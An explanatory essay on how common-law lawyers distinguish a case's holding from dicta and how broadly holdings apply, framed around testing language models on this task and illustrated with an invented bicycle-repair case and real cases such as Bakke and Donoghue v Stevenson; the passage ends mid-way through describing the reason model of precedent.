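# Language models and legal holdings: what it means to identify the governing rule in a case

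## What a holding is and why later courts follow it

In common-law legal systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges make part of the law by deciding cases. The holding of a case is the court's ruling on a legal question that it had to settle in order to decide the case, and it binds later courts. The rest of what the judges write may persuade later courts but doesn't bind them. Lawyers often read old decisions to establish what the judges held. Researchers now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the same, and score them with tests such as CaseHOLD, in which a model must choose the right holding from several candidates. A good score might reflect legal reasoning or something simpler, such as word matching or a memory of famous cases. Telling these apart requires some understanding of how lawyers find holdings.

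### The parts of a decision

Most lawsuits set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and the court only has to decide whose account of the facts to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a case becomes a precedent when the court has to resolve a dispute about the law itself. In such a case, the written decision (called an opinion in the United States and a judgment in England) typically has five parts: the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and which side wins.

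An invented case, *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, will make this concrete. On a Tuesday Anna Marsh takes her green bicycle to a shop for repair. The assistant wheels it into the back and then gives her a ticket. Small print on the ticket disclaims all responsibility for loss or theft. That night the staff leave the bicycle unlocked in the street and a thief takes it. Marsh sues for its value, loses at trial because of the ticket, and appeals. The appeal court's opinion contains this passage:

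> The shop admits that it was careless to leave the bicycle unlocked in the street. Its only defence is the ticket. Ms Marsh received the ticket after she had handed the bicycle over, and a customer cannot agree to a term she has had no chance to read. We might take a different view of a notice on the wall above the counter, which a customer could read before she handed over her property. The appeal succeeds. The shop must pay Ms Marsh $900.

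In the last two sentences, Marsh wins and gets $900. This outcome matters only to her and the shop. *Stare Decisis* (Re, 1975), a talk to American appellate judges, distinguishes a decision's effect on the parties, who can't litigate the same issues again, from its effect as a precedent for other people's cases.

The holding is the part of *Marsh* that applies to other people's cases. A fair statement of it is that a repair shop that carelessly loses a customer's goods cannot rely on a disclaimer the customer had no chance to read before handing the goods over. The court had to rule on that point because the ticket was the shop's only defence. English lawyers more often use the Latin term *ratio decidendi*, the reason for deciding. A reference entry titled *Ratio Decidendi* distinguishes the two terms, using "holding" for the court's answer and "ratio" for the reasoning that the answer required.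 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as equivalents, which is simpler and closer to how most lawyers talk.

The sentence about a notice on the wall is a dictum (plural dicta), a statement in an opinion that is not part of the holding and so does not bind later courts. Corner Cycles had no notice on its wall, and Marsh would have won without the sentence. The classic reason for discounting dicta comes from Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1821, in a passage Re quotes, that judges carefully investigate the question before them but seldom work out what their wider observations would mean for other cases. In *Marsh*, neither side's lawyers had any reason to research or argue about wall notices. A later judge may still find the remark sensible and adopt it, and is more likely to do so if it came from a judge known for scholarship.

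### Which courts bind which

A holding binds only some courts. A binding precedent is an earlier decision that a court must follow because of the rank of the court that made it. Neuberger (2016), in *Willers v Joyce*, briefly explains which courts bind which in England and Wales. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Holdings* (2003), a primer for new law students, does the same for the American federal courts.

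| Court | Whose decisions it must follow | What it does with its own earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High Court (England and Wales) | Court of Appeal, UK Supreme Court | Judges generally follow one another unless they have a powerful reason not to |
| Court of Appeal (England and Wales) | UK Supreme Court | Must follow them, with narrow exceptions |
| UK Supreme Court | No other court's | May depart from them, but seldom does |
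| US federal court of appeals, three-judge panel | US Supreme Court | Must follow them; the full court sitting together may overrule them |
| US Supreme Court | No other court's | May depart from them, but gives them weight |

Whether a court must follow a holding depends on geography as well as rank. A federal trial judge must follow the court of appeals for the judge's own region, or circuit, but may treat another circuit's holdings as advice.

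*Willers* shows how much a court's rank can matter. The trial judge had two inconsistent authorities. A House of Lords decision of 2000 defeated the claim, but a later decision of the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories, supported it. Although the Privy Council's decision was newer and its members are mostly the same senior judges who sit in the UK Supreme Court, it is not a court of the United Kingdom, so the trial judge followed the House of Lords and dismissed the claim. On appeal, nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a judge in that position must follow the binding decision, unless the Privy Council has expressly directed English courts to do otherwise. A reader could not have determined which decision governed by comparing only the reasoning in the two opinions.

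The usual argument for following precedent starts with fairness, because courts should decide like cases alike. It would be strange if a second customer lost a bicycle in the same way at a different shop and got nothing after Marsh got $900. Precedent also makes the law predictable. After *Marsh*, a shop owner knows that a disclaimer handed over late gives no protection. Re adds that precedent spares judges from re-examining every rule in every case, and Neuberger warns that without it the law "becomes anarchic".

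These arguments are weaker when the first decision was a mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, consistency is a reason to treat a correct decision as a guide, but a poor reason to repeat an error. If the first litigant got more or less than the law allowed, giving the next one the same compounds the problem. Common-law systems nonetheless require lower courts to follow decisions they think are wrong. A precedent has force because a court with authority made it, whatever the quality of the reasoning. So any person or model asked for the holding of a case has to report what the court decided. A well-read answerer can easily give the rule that would have been best instead.

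### How a later court can avoid a precedent

Suppose a third customer has used Corner Cycles every month for two years and has received the same ticket each time. Her bicycle disappears too. The court hearing her case can reason that she, unlike Marsh, knew what the ticket said before she handed anything over, and can rule for the shop. The court would be distinguishing *Marsh*, which means declining to apply a precedent because the new case differs in a legally relevant way. *Marsh* remains good law for customers who have never seen the ticket. Even a low-level court may distinguish a decision of the highest court.

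Overruling is more drastic, and fewer courts can do it. A court overrules a precedent by declaring that courts must no longer follow it. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reported that in 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled a decision that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from being fired at will by the president.

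An older example in Re shows that a court can identify a holding correctly and still be reversed when the Supreme Court overrules it. James Girouard, a Seventh-day Adventist, applied for American citizenship and said that he would not take up arms for the country. Three Supreme Court decisions were against him, and in Re's view their principle was "crystal clear". The federal appeals court read them correctly and refused him citizenship. In 1946 the Supreme Court reversed that result and announced that the three cases did not state the correct rule. Their holding was no longer law, although the text of the opinions had not changed.

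### Why readers must work the rule out

Judgments "very rarely identify their own rationes", or holdings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and when a court does state its rule explicitly, later courts do not treat the exact wording as binding. As is typical, the statement of the holding given above appears nowhere in the *Marsh* opinion, and a reader has to assemble it from the facts, the shop's defence and the court's answer. The closest sentence in the opinion, that a customer cannot agree to a term she has had no chance to read, is much broader and would also cover insurance policies and software licences.

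Some judges state the holding more explicitly. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* was a copyright dispute between the owner of Westlaw, a legal research service, and a start-up that had used Westlaw's material to train an AI search engine. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote "We therefore hold" and ruled that Thomson Reuters's materials are copyrightable and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. A word search is enough to find that sentence, but the sentence is about two named companies. A lawyer advising a third company must still decide which features of the materials and of the use the decision depended on.

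Judging which facts count is the core of the skill. Legal Theory Lexicon uses the example of a car accident, in which the colour of the car and the day of the week have no legal importance but the driver's speed or drunkenness may. In *Marsh*, the green paint and the Tuesday clearly don't matter, but it is less obvious whether it matters that the shop did repairs rather than storage or cleaning. Legal theorists have devised formal tests for separating holdings from dicta, but *Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns) argues that the line is harder to draw than lawyers tend to assume. *Scope of Applicability* (Kozel 2017) likewise regards the distinction as a useful start that causes trouble in practice. Legal Theory Lexicon goes further and calls the question "what is the holding?" inherently ambiguous, since it can mean the narrowest reasoning that supports the result or the rule that the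 court was trying to announce. It advises students to look for both.

Two kinds of summary help readers, and both supply material for testing and training AI systems. The first is the holding statement, a short sentence saying what a case held, often in brackets after a citation: *Marsh v. Corner Cycles* (holding that a repair shop cannot rely on a disclaimer first shown to the customer after it took the goods). Judges routinely write these when they cite earlier decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Modes of Constitutional Analysis* records a real one, in which the US Supreme Court described a 1916 case as holding that a state referendum was "part of the legislative power". A judge who writes a holding statement is using the old case to decide a new one, so the statement may cover only one aspect of what the earlier court did.

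A headnote is a legal publisher's summary of a point of law in an opinion, and it has no legal force. Montgomery-Reeves writes that Westlaw's editors aim for no more than 800 characters, include only the essential facts, and generally follow the opinion's language, while making sure that each headnote makes sense to someone who has not read the opinion. The court found the headnotes original enough for copyright protection. That finding concerned copyright, but it fits what the *Marsh* example suggests, which is that to restate a court's point so that it stands alone, the writer has to make choices that the opinion doesn't settle.

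### Five tasks under one name

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which advises judges in England and Wales, defines a large language model as an AI model that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. A chatbot built on one writes its answer by repeating such predictions. It does not look up the law unless its makers connect it to a legal database. The guidance cautions that the most probable wording is not necessarily the most accurate, and that what chatbots say about the law often draws heavily on American and historic material. This matters for precedent because the right answer depends on the jurisdiction and the date. Since published opinions are full of case names followed by "holding that", a model can also produce a sentence that has the form of a holding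 even when its content is wrong.

People say "identifying the holding" of at least five different tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

1. Picking the holding from a list. The model sees several holding statements and chooses one. It need not compose anything, and it may be able to rule out the wrong options without understanding the right one: if only one option mentions a repair shop, the choice is easy.

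2. Locating the holding in the opinion. The model points to the passage where the court settles the question. ROSS's search engine did work of this general kind. As Montgomery-Reeves explains, it answered legal questions with passages from a bank of about ten million opinions and wrote nothing of its own. A system like that could return the right paragraph of *Marsh* and leave the user to decide how far the rule extends.

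3. Stating the holding. The model reads the opinion and writes the rule, with no options to choose from. It has to leave out the Tuesday, keep the timing of the ticket, and settle on "repair shop", "business" or something in between.

4. Applying the holding to new facts. A dry cleaner takes a coat, then hands over a ticket with a disclaimer, then loses the coat. Does *Marsh* govern? *A Formal Model of Ratio Decidendi*, a chapter from research on AI and law, treats identifying the authoritative part of a precedent and showing how it applies to different facts as separate requirements, and says that predicting or justifying a precedent's effect takes both.

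5. Checking that the holding still stands. A higher court may have overruled *Marsh* last month, or a legislature may have passed a statute on repair shops. No amount of skill in reading the *Marsh* opinion will reveal this, because the answer lies in documents that did not exist when the court wrote it.

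## Tests for separating a holding from the rest of an opinion

Most American courts identify a holding by whether it was necessary to the result. Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* connects this approach with the view that courts exist mainly to settle disputes and make law only as a by-product. But lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means, and Tyler finds four inconsistent accounts of a holding in recent Supreme Court opinions. Legal scholars have tried to supply a more definite procedure that a reader can carry out on the text. The three best-developed attempts agree on simple cases but differ when a court gives two reasons for one result.

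### Reversing the proposition

The oldest of the three tests comes from Eugene Wambaugh's *The Study of Cases* (2nd ed., 1894), and Abramowicz and Stearns reprint the instructions. The reader carefully writes out the supposed rule, inserts "a word reversing its meaning", and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed rule. If it could, the original statement is a dictum. Wambaugh thought even a beginner could apply the test.

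The test works well on *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the stolen bicycle. Marsh would lose if the rule about the late ticket were reversed, so that rule is the holding. The remark about wall notices is a dictum, because Marsh would win even if it were reversed. *Marsh* has one issue and one line of argument from the facts to the result, and Abramowicz and Stearns accept that a necessity test suits such cases.

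Wambaugh added that a case is no precedent for a proposition that was "neither consciously nor unconsciously in the mind of the court". This condition stops readers from extracting a rule that the judges never had in mind, but it also means readers must infer the judges' unconscious thoughts from a written opinion.

### Collecting the material facts

Arthur Goodhart proposed a different method in a 1930 article, *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case*. The reader identifies the facts the judge treated as material, meaning important to the decision. The holding is the proposition that when those facts occur, the court's result follows. Judges rarely sort the facts themselves, so Goodhart presumed that facts of "person, time, place, kind, and amount" are immaterial and that other facts are material, unless the court indicates otherwise.

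In *Marsh*, the default removes Anna Marsh's identity, the Tuesday, the $900 and probably the fact that the goods were a bicycle. It leaves a customer, a business that took goods for repair, a disclaimer that came too late, and a careless loss. If a repairer carelessly lost someone's violin on a Friday after a similarly late disclaimer, the material facts would be the same. Under Goodhart's method, if a judge decides that one fact defeats a claim and then adds that the claim would have succeeded without it, the addition is a dictum.

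Two critics found the method less mechanical than it looks. Julius Stone pointed out that a reader can describe the same fact at several levels of generality, and each level produces a different holding. A.W.B. Simpson argued that facts become material only because of the legal principle the judge is applying, so the reader needs the principle before identifying the material facts. Simpson also wrote that there may be as many ways of finding a ratio "as there are ways of finding a lost cat". Goodhart replied that no method could make every precedent determinate.

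The approach has kept some followers. A California appeal court used a version of it in 1984, and Lücke calls it the best explanation of the ratio decidendi yet proposed, once two ambiguities are resolved. Lücke takes a material fact to be one that matters to the justification of the decision, and says a later judge should compare the actual facts of the two cases by analogy. This reading is probably closer to how judges work, but it loses much of the simplicity that made the original attractive.

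### Following the court's reasoning

Abramowicz and Stearns agree with Goodhart that finding a holding starts with the facts, but they think the reader must also look at the court's reasoning, because judges get from facts to results by argument. They define a holding as the propositions along the court's chosen path of reasoning that the court actually decided, that rest on the facts of the case, and that lead to the judgment. Everything else is dicta. The reader follows the path this court took, even if another judge might have reached the same result by a different one. If the court took two paths, the reader follows both.

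To apply the definition, a reader lists the propositions in the opinion and asks how each connects to the result. Abramowicz and Stearns use two logical relations:

- P is necessary to Q if the court could not assert Q while denying P.
- P is sufficient for Q if the court could not assert P while denying Q.

A proposition is "supportive" if it is necessary to, or sufficient for, either the result or another supportive proposition. Support can therefore be indirect. If A is sufficient for B, and the court could not have reached its result without B, then A is supportive even though the court could have established B another way. Abramowicz and Stearns presume that supportive propositions are holdings and consider reasons for exceptions. Under Wambaugh's test, only necessary propositions are holdings, so A would be a dictum.

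### One opinion with two reasons

*Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), Abramowicz and Stearns's main example, illustrates the difference. The medical school at Davis reserved 16 of its 100 places for applicants from specified racial minorities. Allan Bakke, a white applicant the school had rejected, sued. Justice Lewis Powell, who announced the Supreme Court's judgment, ruled that a public university may classify applicants by race only if its method is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. One of the interests the school claimed was a diverse student body.

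Powell accepted that diversity was a compelling interest but rejected the reserved places, apparently for two separate reasons. The first was that a scheme focused on race alone would hinder genuine diversity. The second was that Harvard pursued diversity without reserving places, by treating race as one "plus" in a single competition for all of them. Powell didn't make clear whether the second reason would have been enough alone. Abramowicz and Stearns assume for the sake of analysis that it would, and the table does the same. (The Supreme Court struck down Harvard's use of race in admissions in 2023, so *Bakke* matters here only for its structure.)

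| Statement in Powell's opinion | Wambaugh | Goodhart | Abramowicz and Stearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantee of equal protection covers white people | Holding | Holding | Holding |
| Focusing on race alone hinders genuine diversity | Dictum | Holding | Holding |
| Harvard's plan shows that a university need not reserve places | Dictum | Holding | Holding |
| An applicant rejected under Harvard's plan would have no constitutional complaint | Dictum | Dictum | Probably dictum, since the case concerned Davis's plan |

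The two middle rows each reverse one of Powell's statements. If he had believed that the Davis scheme promoted genuine diversity, Davis would still have lost, because Harvard's plan showed that Davis didn't need to reserve places. If he had reversed only the point about Harvard, Davis would still have lost, because its scheme hindered the diversity it was meant to achieve. Wambaugh's test therefore makes both statements dicta, which leaves the opinion with no holding on why the diversity defence failed. Yet the defence would have succeeded if Powell had reversed both statements.

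The test fails because it removes one support for the decision at a time and leaves the other in place. When each support is sufficient alone, removing either one leaves the result unchanged, but that doesn't mean the result would stand if both were removed.

Wambaugh noticed the difficulty but equivocated, saying that a case that turns on two points may not be an authority "of the strongest sort" on either, but has some authority on each. The Supreme Court was firmer in the 1940s, writing in *Woods v. Interstate Realty* that where a decision rests on two or more grounds, "none can be relegated to the ...". Goodhart agreed, which is why the table records two holdings in that column. But Abramowicz and Stearns object that Goodhart's method doesn't justify this answer, since a list of material facts provides no way to handle two sets of facts that would each lead to the same result. Their own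 definition does justify it, because the court relied on both lines of reasoning.

If every alternative ground counts as a holding, a judge who wants to settle more law than the case requires can do so by adding grounds. The judge may also argue each one less carefully, because none has to support the result alone. Abramowicz and Stearns acknowledge both dangers and still count alternative grounds as holdings.

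In *United States v. Johnson* (2001), two federal appeals judges disagreed about what counts as dicta. Judge Tashima defined dicta as anything unnecessary to the result. Judge Kozinski answered that, under this definition, a court that gives two sufficient reasons for its result has no holding. He proposed that a court "necessarily" decides an issue whenever it undeniably decides it, even if it could have avoided doing so. Abramowicz and Stearns call this creative redefinition and object that it lets judges make binding law on any question they treat with enough care.

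Kozinski's approach took hold in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Leval (2006), in *Dicta About Dicta*, opens with an extradition case in which that court rebuked a trial judge for not following a dictum. LexBlog's *A Primer on Ninth Circuit Binding Dicta* (2024) describes recent criticism of the rule by Judge Forrest, who sits on the circuit and traced the rule to a concurring opinion that only four judges supported. Forrest asked why the Ninth Circuit couldn't tell holdings from dicta when every other federal appeals court seemed able to.

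Reversal also gives odd results when a court rules more broadly than it had to. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), two of three appeals judges ruled that a law school could not use race to pursue diversity at all, while the third would have struck down the programme on narrower grounds. The broad ruling was unnecessary, but Abramowicz and Stearns see no doubt that it was what the court held. (How generally to state a rule is a separate problem, which arises even when a court gives one reason.)

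### When no reasoning has a majority

A reader must know which opinion to analyse before using any of these tests. In *Bakke*, lawyers disagreed about that too. Four justices, led by Stevens, agreed with Powell that the school had to admit Bakke, but they relied on a civil rights statute and did not reach the constitutional question. Another four, led by Brennan, applied a more lenient constitutional test than Powell and would have upheld the Davis programme. Five justices therefore voted for Bakke, and a different group of five thought that a university could sometimes consider race. Only Powell belonged to both groups, and no other justice shared all of his reasoning.

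The Supreme Court had set a rule for such decisions a year earlier, in *Marks v. United States*. When a majority agrees on the result but not on the reason, the holding is the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds. This works if the broader position includes the narrower one. Suppose two justices would strike down every plan that considers race and three would strike down only those with fixed quotas. All five agree that quotas are unlawful, so the narrower position has five votes.

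Abramowicz and Stearns believe that *Marks* easily identifies Powell's opinion as controlling. Of the justices who would allow some use of race, Powell would have allowed the least, and of those who struck down the Davis plan, he would have struck down the fewest other plans. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether to apply *Marks* to *Bakke*. The Ninth Circuit did, but the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits refused to. When the issue reached the Supreme Court in 2003, the justices avoided it by agreeing with Powell's analysis on its merits. They were free to do so because the *Marks* rule is for lower courts. Writing a one-sentence holding for *Bakke* therefore means taking a side on whether *Marks* makes Powell's opinion controlling.

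Sometimes neither position is a narrower version of the other. In *Freeman v. United States* (2011), five justices agreed that a prisoner who had made a plea bargain could seek a shorter sentence after the recommended range for the crime fell. Four gave one reason and the fifth gave a different one. The appeals courts split over which opinion controlled, and therefore over whether other prisoners with plea bargains could do the same. In 2018 the Supreme Court settled the sentencing question in another case but left the meaning of *Marks* unresolved.

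A similar problem arises in English appeal courts, where several judges may each write a judgment and agree on the result but give subtly different reasons. In *Kay v Lambeth*, seven judges sat in the House of Lords, and lawyers could find several competing rationes in their judgments.

### How often judges use the distinction

In 2012 Chief Justice Roberts voted to uphold the Affordable Care Act as an exercise of Congress's power to tax, after concluding that Congress could not have passed it under its power over commerce. He said he reached the tax question only because the commerce argument failed, which would make his conclusion about commerce part of the holding. Justice Ginsburg thought that conclusion had not determined the outcome. In *Dicta, Schmicta*, Klein and Devins (2013) start from this disagreement and ask whether labeling a statement holding or dicta makes any difference to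 lower-court judges.

Klein and Devins examined the years 2008 to 2010, for which the Westlaw database held about 700,000 federal and state cases. Nearly 14,000 opinions mentioned the distinction between holding and dictum. Klein and Devins coded how the judges used it and found about 220 cases in which a lower court refused to follow a higher court's statement because it was a dictum. That was about 1 in 4,000 of all cases in the federal courts of appeals, 1 in 2,000 in federal trial courts and 1 in 4,000 in state courts. Lawyers made the argument much more often. Over the same three years, briefs to the federal courts of appeals contained 8,406 references to dicta, and briefs to state appeal courts contained 12,946.

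The rate of 1 in 4,000 is weak evidence of what judges do when a dictum is in their way, because most lawsuits involve no dictum that anyone wants to avoid. The count also misses judges who silently ignored a dictum. But even among the 14,000 opinions that mention the distinction between holding and dictum, fewer than 2% used it to reject something a higher court had written. Those mentions are only a rough guide to how often the subject came up, but the choice of denominator alone can't explain why such rejections are so rare.

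Lawyers may rarely invoke the distinction because they have absorbed it so well. They learn it as students, drop weak arguments before they reach a judge, and agree about most cases anyway. The rule against driving on the wrong side of the road likewise has an effect even though few people are fined for breaking it. But the comparison is imperfect because a driver must keep to one side, while a judge is merely permitted to disregard a dictum. If judges almost never use that permission, they may not want it or may not think they really have it. A lower-court judge might also follow a dictum because it is sensible, which is how the doctrine is meant to work.

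Later evidence suggests that trial judges have become more deferential in general. In *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (2017), Devins and Klein drew 200 federal trial court cases at random from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012. They left out neutral citations and used a commercial citation service to classify the rest by whether the judge followed the earlier case or resisted it, usually by distinguishing it. Between 1932 and 1972, judges resisted about half of the higher-court precedents they engaged with. By 2012, they resisted 6% of those from their own court of appeals and 8% of those from the Supreme Court. For court of appeals precedents, the decline remained after Devins and Klein controlled for the age of the precedent, the type of case, the judges' party backgrounds and, in one analysis, workload.

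The number of cases in the sample that resisted court of appeals precedents hardly changed, from 8 in 1932 to 10 in 2012, while the number of such precedents that judges followed rose from 10 to 157. Devins and Klein read this as a sign that subordinate judges were looking for direction, and suggest that computerised research, more law clerks and heavier caseloads all contributed. But better research tools also make it easier to find a precedent that fits, and a judge who has one has less need to explain away another. The study also covers every kind of resistance, most of which has nothing to do with dicta.

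Some evidence suggests that the distinction affects how Supreme Court justices behave towards one another. Hall, Macher and Khun (2017), in *Holding versus Dicta*, propose that the ideologically middle member of the majority controls the holding, because the opinion's author needs that vote, while the author controls the dicta. They tested this using two kinds of separate opinion. In a special concurrence, a justice supports the result but rejects the majority's legal rule, so these opinions should reflect disagreement over the holding. In a general concurrence, a justice joins the majority opinion and adds something, which often reflects disagreement over the dicta. The pattern of concurrences supported their theory.

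Hall and colleagues infer what the justices disliked from the type of concurrence, which is a less direct measure than classifying the passages they objected to. If the inference is sound, it suggests that the distinction between holdings and dicta matters in practice, because justices would have little reason to bargain over them separately if both had the same effect. The justices may also simply want to avoid so many special concurrences that an opinion loses its majority and lower courts have to work out the holding under *Marks*.

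The distinction can still decide a case. Federal courts may overturn a state conviction for legal error only if the state court went against law that the Supreme Court had clearly established in its holdings. In *Andrew v. White* (2025), an appeals court had ruled that a principle in an earlier Supreme Court opinion was not a holding. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the prisoner's case back. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* uses the case to show how hard it is to separate a holding from the rest of an opinion.

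Lower courts' rare use of the distinction between holding and dicta is therefore better evidence of how much they defer than of whether the distinction exists. It can also mislead anyone who tests a language model against what later courts did. A model that treated every sentence in a Supreme Court opinion as binding would seldom contradict the lower courts in Klein and Devins's study, even though it could not distinguish holdings from the rest of the opinion.

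## How broad a holding is and how later courts narrow it

Lawyers who agree about which part of an opinion is the holding can still disagree about how widely it applies. The standard example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish case decided in 1932 by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest civil court. Scottish Law Reports' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) gives the facts as Mrs Donoghue alleged them. In August 1928 a friend bought her ice cream and a bottle of ginger beer at a café in Paisley. The bottle had a metal cap, and its dark glass hid the contents. She drank some of the ginger beer, and when her friend poured out the rest, a decomposed snail floated into the tumbler. She said that she suffered shock and severe gastro-enteritis, and she claimed damages from the manufacturer, David Stevenson.

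Donoghue had no contract with Stevenson and had not even bought the drink. Brown explains in *The Mouse and the Snail* (2022) that English courts at the time allowed claims for negligence, or careless harm, only in a limited set of situations. Both sides accepted that Scots law was the same on this question. The Lords had to decide whether a manufacturer in Stevenson's position owed any duty of care to a consumer in Donoghue's. They ruled for her by three votes to two, without deciding whether there had really been a snail.

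### From one snail to all careless harm

The opinions support, or at least suggest, rules of very different breadth.

| Possible holding | Where it comes from | Another case it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer must take care to keep snails out of opaque bottles of ginger beer | The bare facts | A second snail |
| A manufacturer must take care over food or drink that will reach the consumer with no reasonable chance of examination on the way | The headnote | Poisoned chocolates in a sealed box |
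| The same duty covers household articles | Lord Atkin's examples | Soap that burns the skin |
| The same duty covers manufactured products in general | Lord Atkin's concluding statement | A faulty drill in a sealed box |
| Anyone who makes or repairs anything must take care towards everyone who lawfully uses it | Lords Buckmaster and Tomlin, dissenting | A badly built house |
| Everyone must take care to avoid foreseeable injury to the people their actions closely and directly affect | Lord Atkin's "neighbour" principle | A careless driver |

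Nobody defended the narrowest version of the holding, which would cover only snails. A few years earlier, a Scottish court had ruled for the manufacturer in a case about a mouse in ginger beer, and Donoghue's lawyers conceded that they could not distinguish it. Buckmaster agreed that the only difference was that "a mouse is not a snail".

The dissenters used the fifth version as an argument against her. They reasoned that if a maker of ginger beer owed a duty to people with whom he had no contract, so must the builder of a house. Buckmaster asked, "If one step, why not fifty?", and Tomlin thought it logically impossible to stop short of that. Atkin stopped at a narrower rule. He warned judges against stating the law more widely than a case requires, and wrote that in this field only the actual decision should carry authority. Yet his neighbour principle, the most famous passage in the case,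 is far wider than a dispute about a bottle required, so by his own advice it is a dictum. His concluding statement also left its limits unclear. He approved the reasoning of a New York court that had held a car maker liable, but left open whether a British court would reach the same result on those facts, since the first buyer of a car may have a chance to examine it.

Julius Stone turned the difficulty into a general argument against Goodhart's method in *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi* (1959). In a simplified form, these are the levels of generality at which a reader can describe the facts of *Donoghue*:

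- The cause of the harm was a snail, a foreign body, or anything noxious.
- It came in a bottle of ginger beer, an item of food or drink, a household article, or any product at all.
- The defendant was a manufacturer, someone who makes or repairs things, or anyone who handles them.
- The harm was physical illness, illness or shock, or any kind of loss.

These four lists yield 108 combinations (3 × 4 × 3 × 3), and Donoghue wins under every one, so the result gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. Stone concluded that the case alone does not determine the level of generality. Later judges choose it by considering other cases and the consequences, and they make some law in doing so.

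The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises reading a judgment as a whole, because the court's reasoning tends to support one level of generality over another. In Donoghue v Stevenson, Lord Atkin's reasoning depended on the fact that the consumer had no chance to examine the product. That is as true of sealed soap as of ginger beer, so a rule limited to drinks fits his reasoning badly. But reasoning can rule out some levels of generality and still leave more than one. Lord Thankerton, who also voted for Donoghue, relied on the fact that Stevenson had intentionally prevented any examination and so brought himself into a direct relationship with the drinker. On that ground, a manufacturer whose goods merely happened to go unexamined might not be liable. The encyclopedia accepts that some judgments leave the level unclear, and that others give examples of a category without defining it.

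### Rules that later courts may narrow

Some theorists hold that a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. They have to explain why a court may distinguish a precedent when the new case seems to meet the rule's conditions. Joseph Raz answered in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that later courts have a limited power to change the rule. A later court may add conditions to the rule but must keep all the existing ones, and the amended rule must still produce the original result.

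In *Marsh v. Corner Cycles*, the invented case of the late disclaimer, Anna Marsh had never seen the ticket, and its print was small. A later court that wants to rule against a regular customer who knew the ticket's wording from earlier visits can add "unless the customer already knew the terms" to the rule, because Marsh would still win. It could not add "unless the disclaimer was in small print", because Marsh would then lose.

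The most obvious obstacle to the claim in *Donoghue* was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, and the claim depended on how broadly the Lords read that case's holding. In *Winterbottom*, decided decades earlier, a man hurt when a defective carriage broke down had sued someone with whom he had no contract, and lost. Buckmaster took the decision to mean that the maker of any article is not liable to a stranger harmed by its careless construction. Atkin answered that the man had alleged only a duty arising from a contract, so the case was no authority on duties that exist without one. Tomlin objected that the man had alleged negligence as well.

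Raz's conditions are easy to satisfy, because two sets of facts always differ somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two objections. The first is that lawyers don't normally think that distinguishing changes the law. They tend to assume that the rule always had unstated exceptions, and students learn to look for them. The second is that the lowest court would, oddly, have the power to rewrite rules made by the highest. Raz suggested restricting the power to changes that the first court would itself have made, and Frederick Schauer adopted a presumption against distinguishing, but according to the encyclopedia, judges observe neither restriction in practice.

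Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin take a stricter view in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008). They argue that a rule hardly constrains anyone if any later judge may amend it whenever its result is unwelcome, so a court must either apply the earlier court's rule or, if it has the authority, overrule it. On their view, distinguishing a case is partially overruling it. The regular customer would therefore win against Corner Cycles in every court that lacked the power to overrule *Marsh*.

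This view makes precedent predictable, but it requires lower courts to apply a rule to situations its makers never considered. It also fits poorly with practice, because even junior judges distinguish the decisions of higher courts without being accused of disobedience. And it makes Stone's problem more serious. If only the highest court can correct an over-broad rule, a great deal depends on whether the rule in *Donoghue* concerned drinks, products or neighbours, and the Lords never settled on one wording.

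Another explanation of distinguishing is that the court's justification binds and the rule is only shorthand for it. Stephen Perry and Michael Moore have defended versions of this view. A later judge may then distinguish a case whenever its justification does not apply to the new facts. But *Donoghue* would then bind courts in every situation its justification covers, including those merely similar to the facts of the case. Common-law courts treat such analogies as persuasive and only the holding as binding.

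### Decisions about which reasons were stronger

Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on precedent, proposed that a court deciding a case weighs the reasons on each side, and that later courts must treat its conclusion as correct. The holding identifies the facts that the court thought decisive and nothing else in the case outweighed. A later court may distinguish the case by pointing to a new fact, but not to one already present in the first case, because that would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly.

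A court that thought *Marsh* wrong might still seize on a trivial difference, for example by confining the case to bicycles and ruling against the owner of a violin. Lamond argues that the difference must itself strengthen the case for the opposite result. The fact that the item is a violin does not help the shop's case, whereas the customer's knowledge of the terms does. This test assumes that judges can compare the strength of reasons in a decision they think mistaken, which Alexander has argued is not generally possible.

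John Horty, a philosopher and logician, formalized the approach as the reason model. Its basic unit is the factor, a typical fact pattern that favours one side in a type of dispute. In trade secret disputes, for example, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) lists the fact that others could reverse-engineer the product as a factor for the defendant. A bribe from the defendant to one of the plaintiff's employees is a factor for the plaintiff.

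Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives a clear statement of the model. A case has three parts, written ⟨X, R, s⟩:

- X is the set of all the factors present.
- s is the side that won.
- R is the court's reason, a set of factors in X that favour s. It represents the holding.

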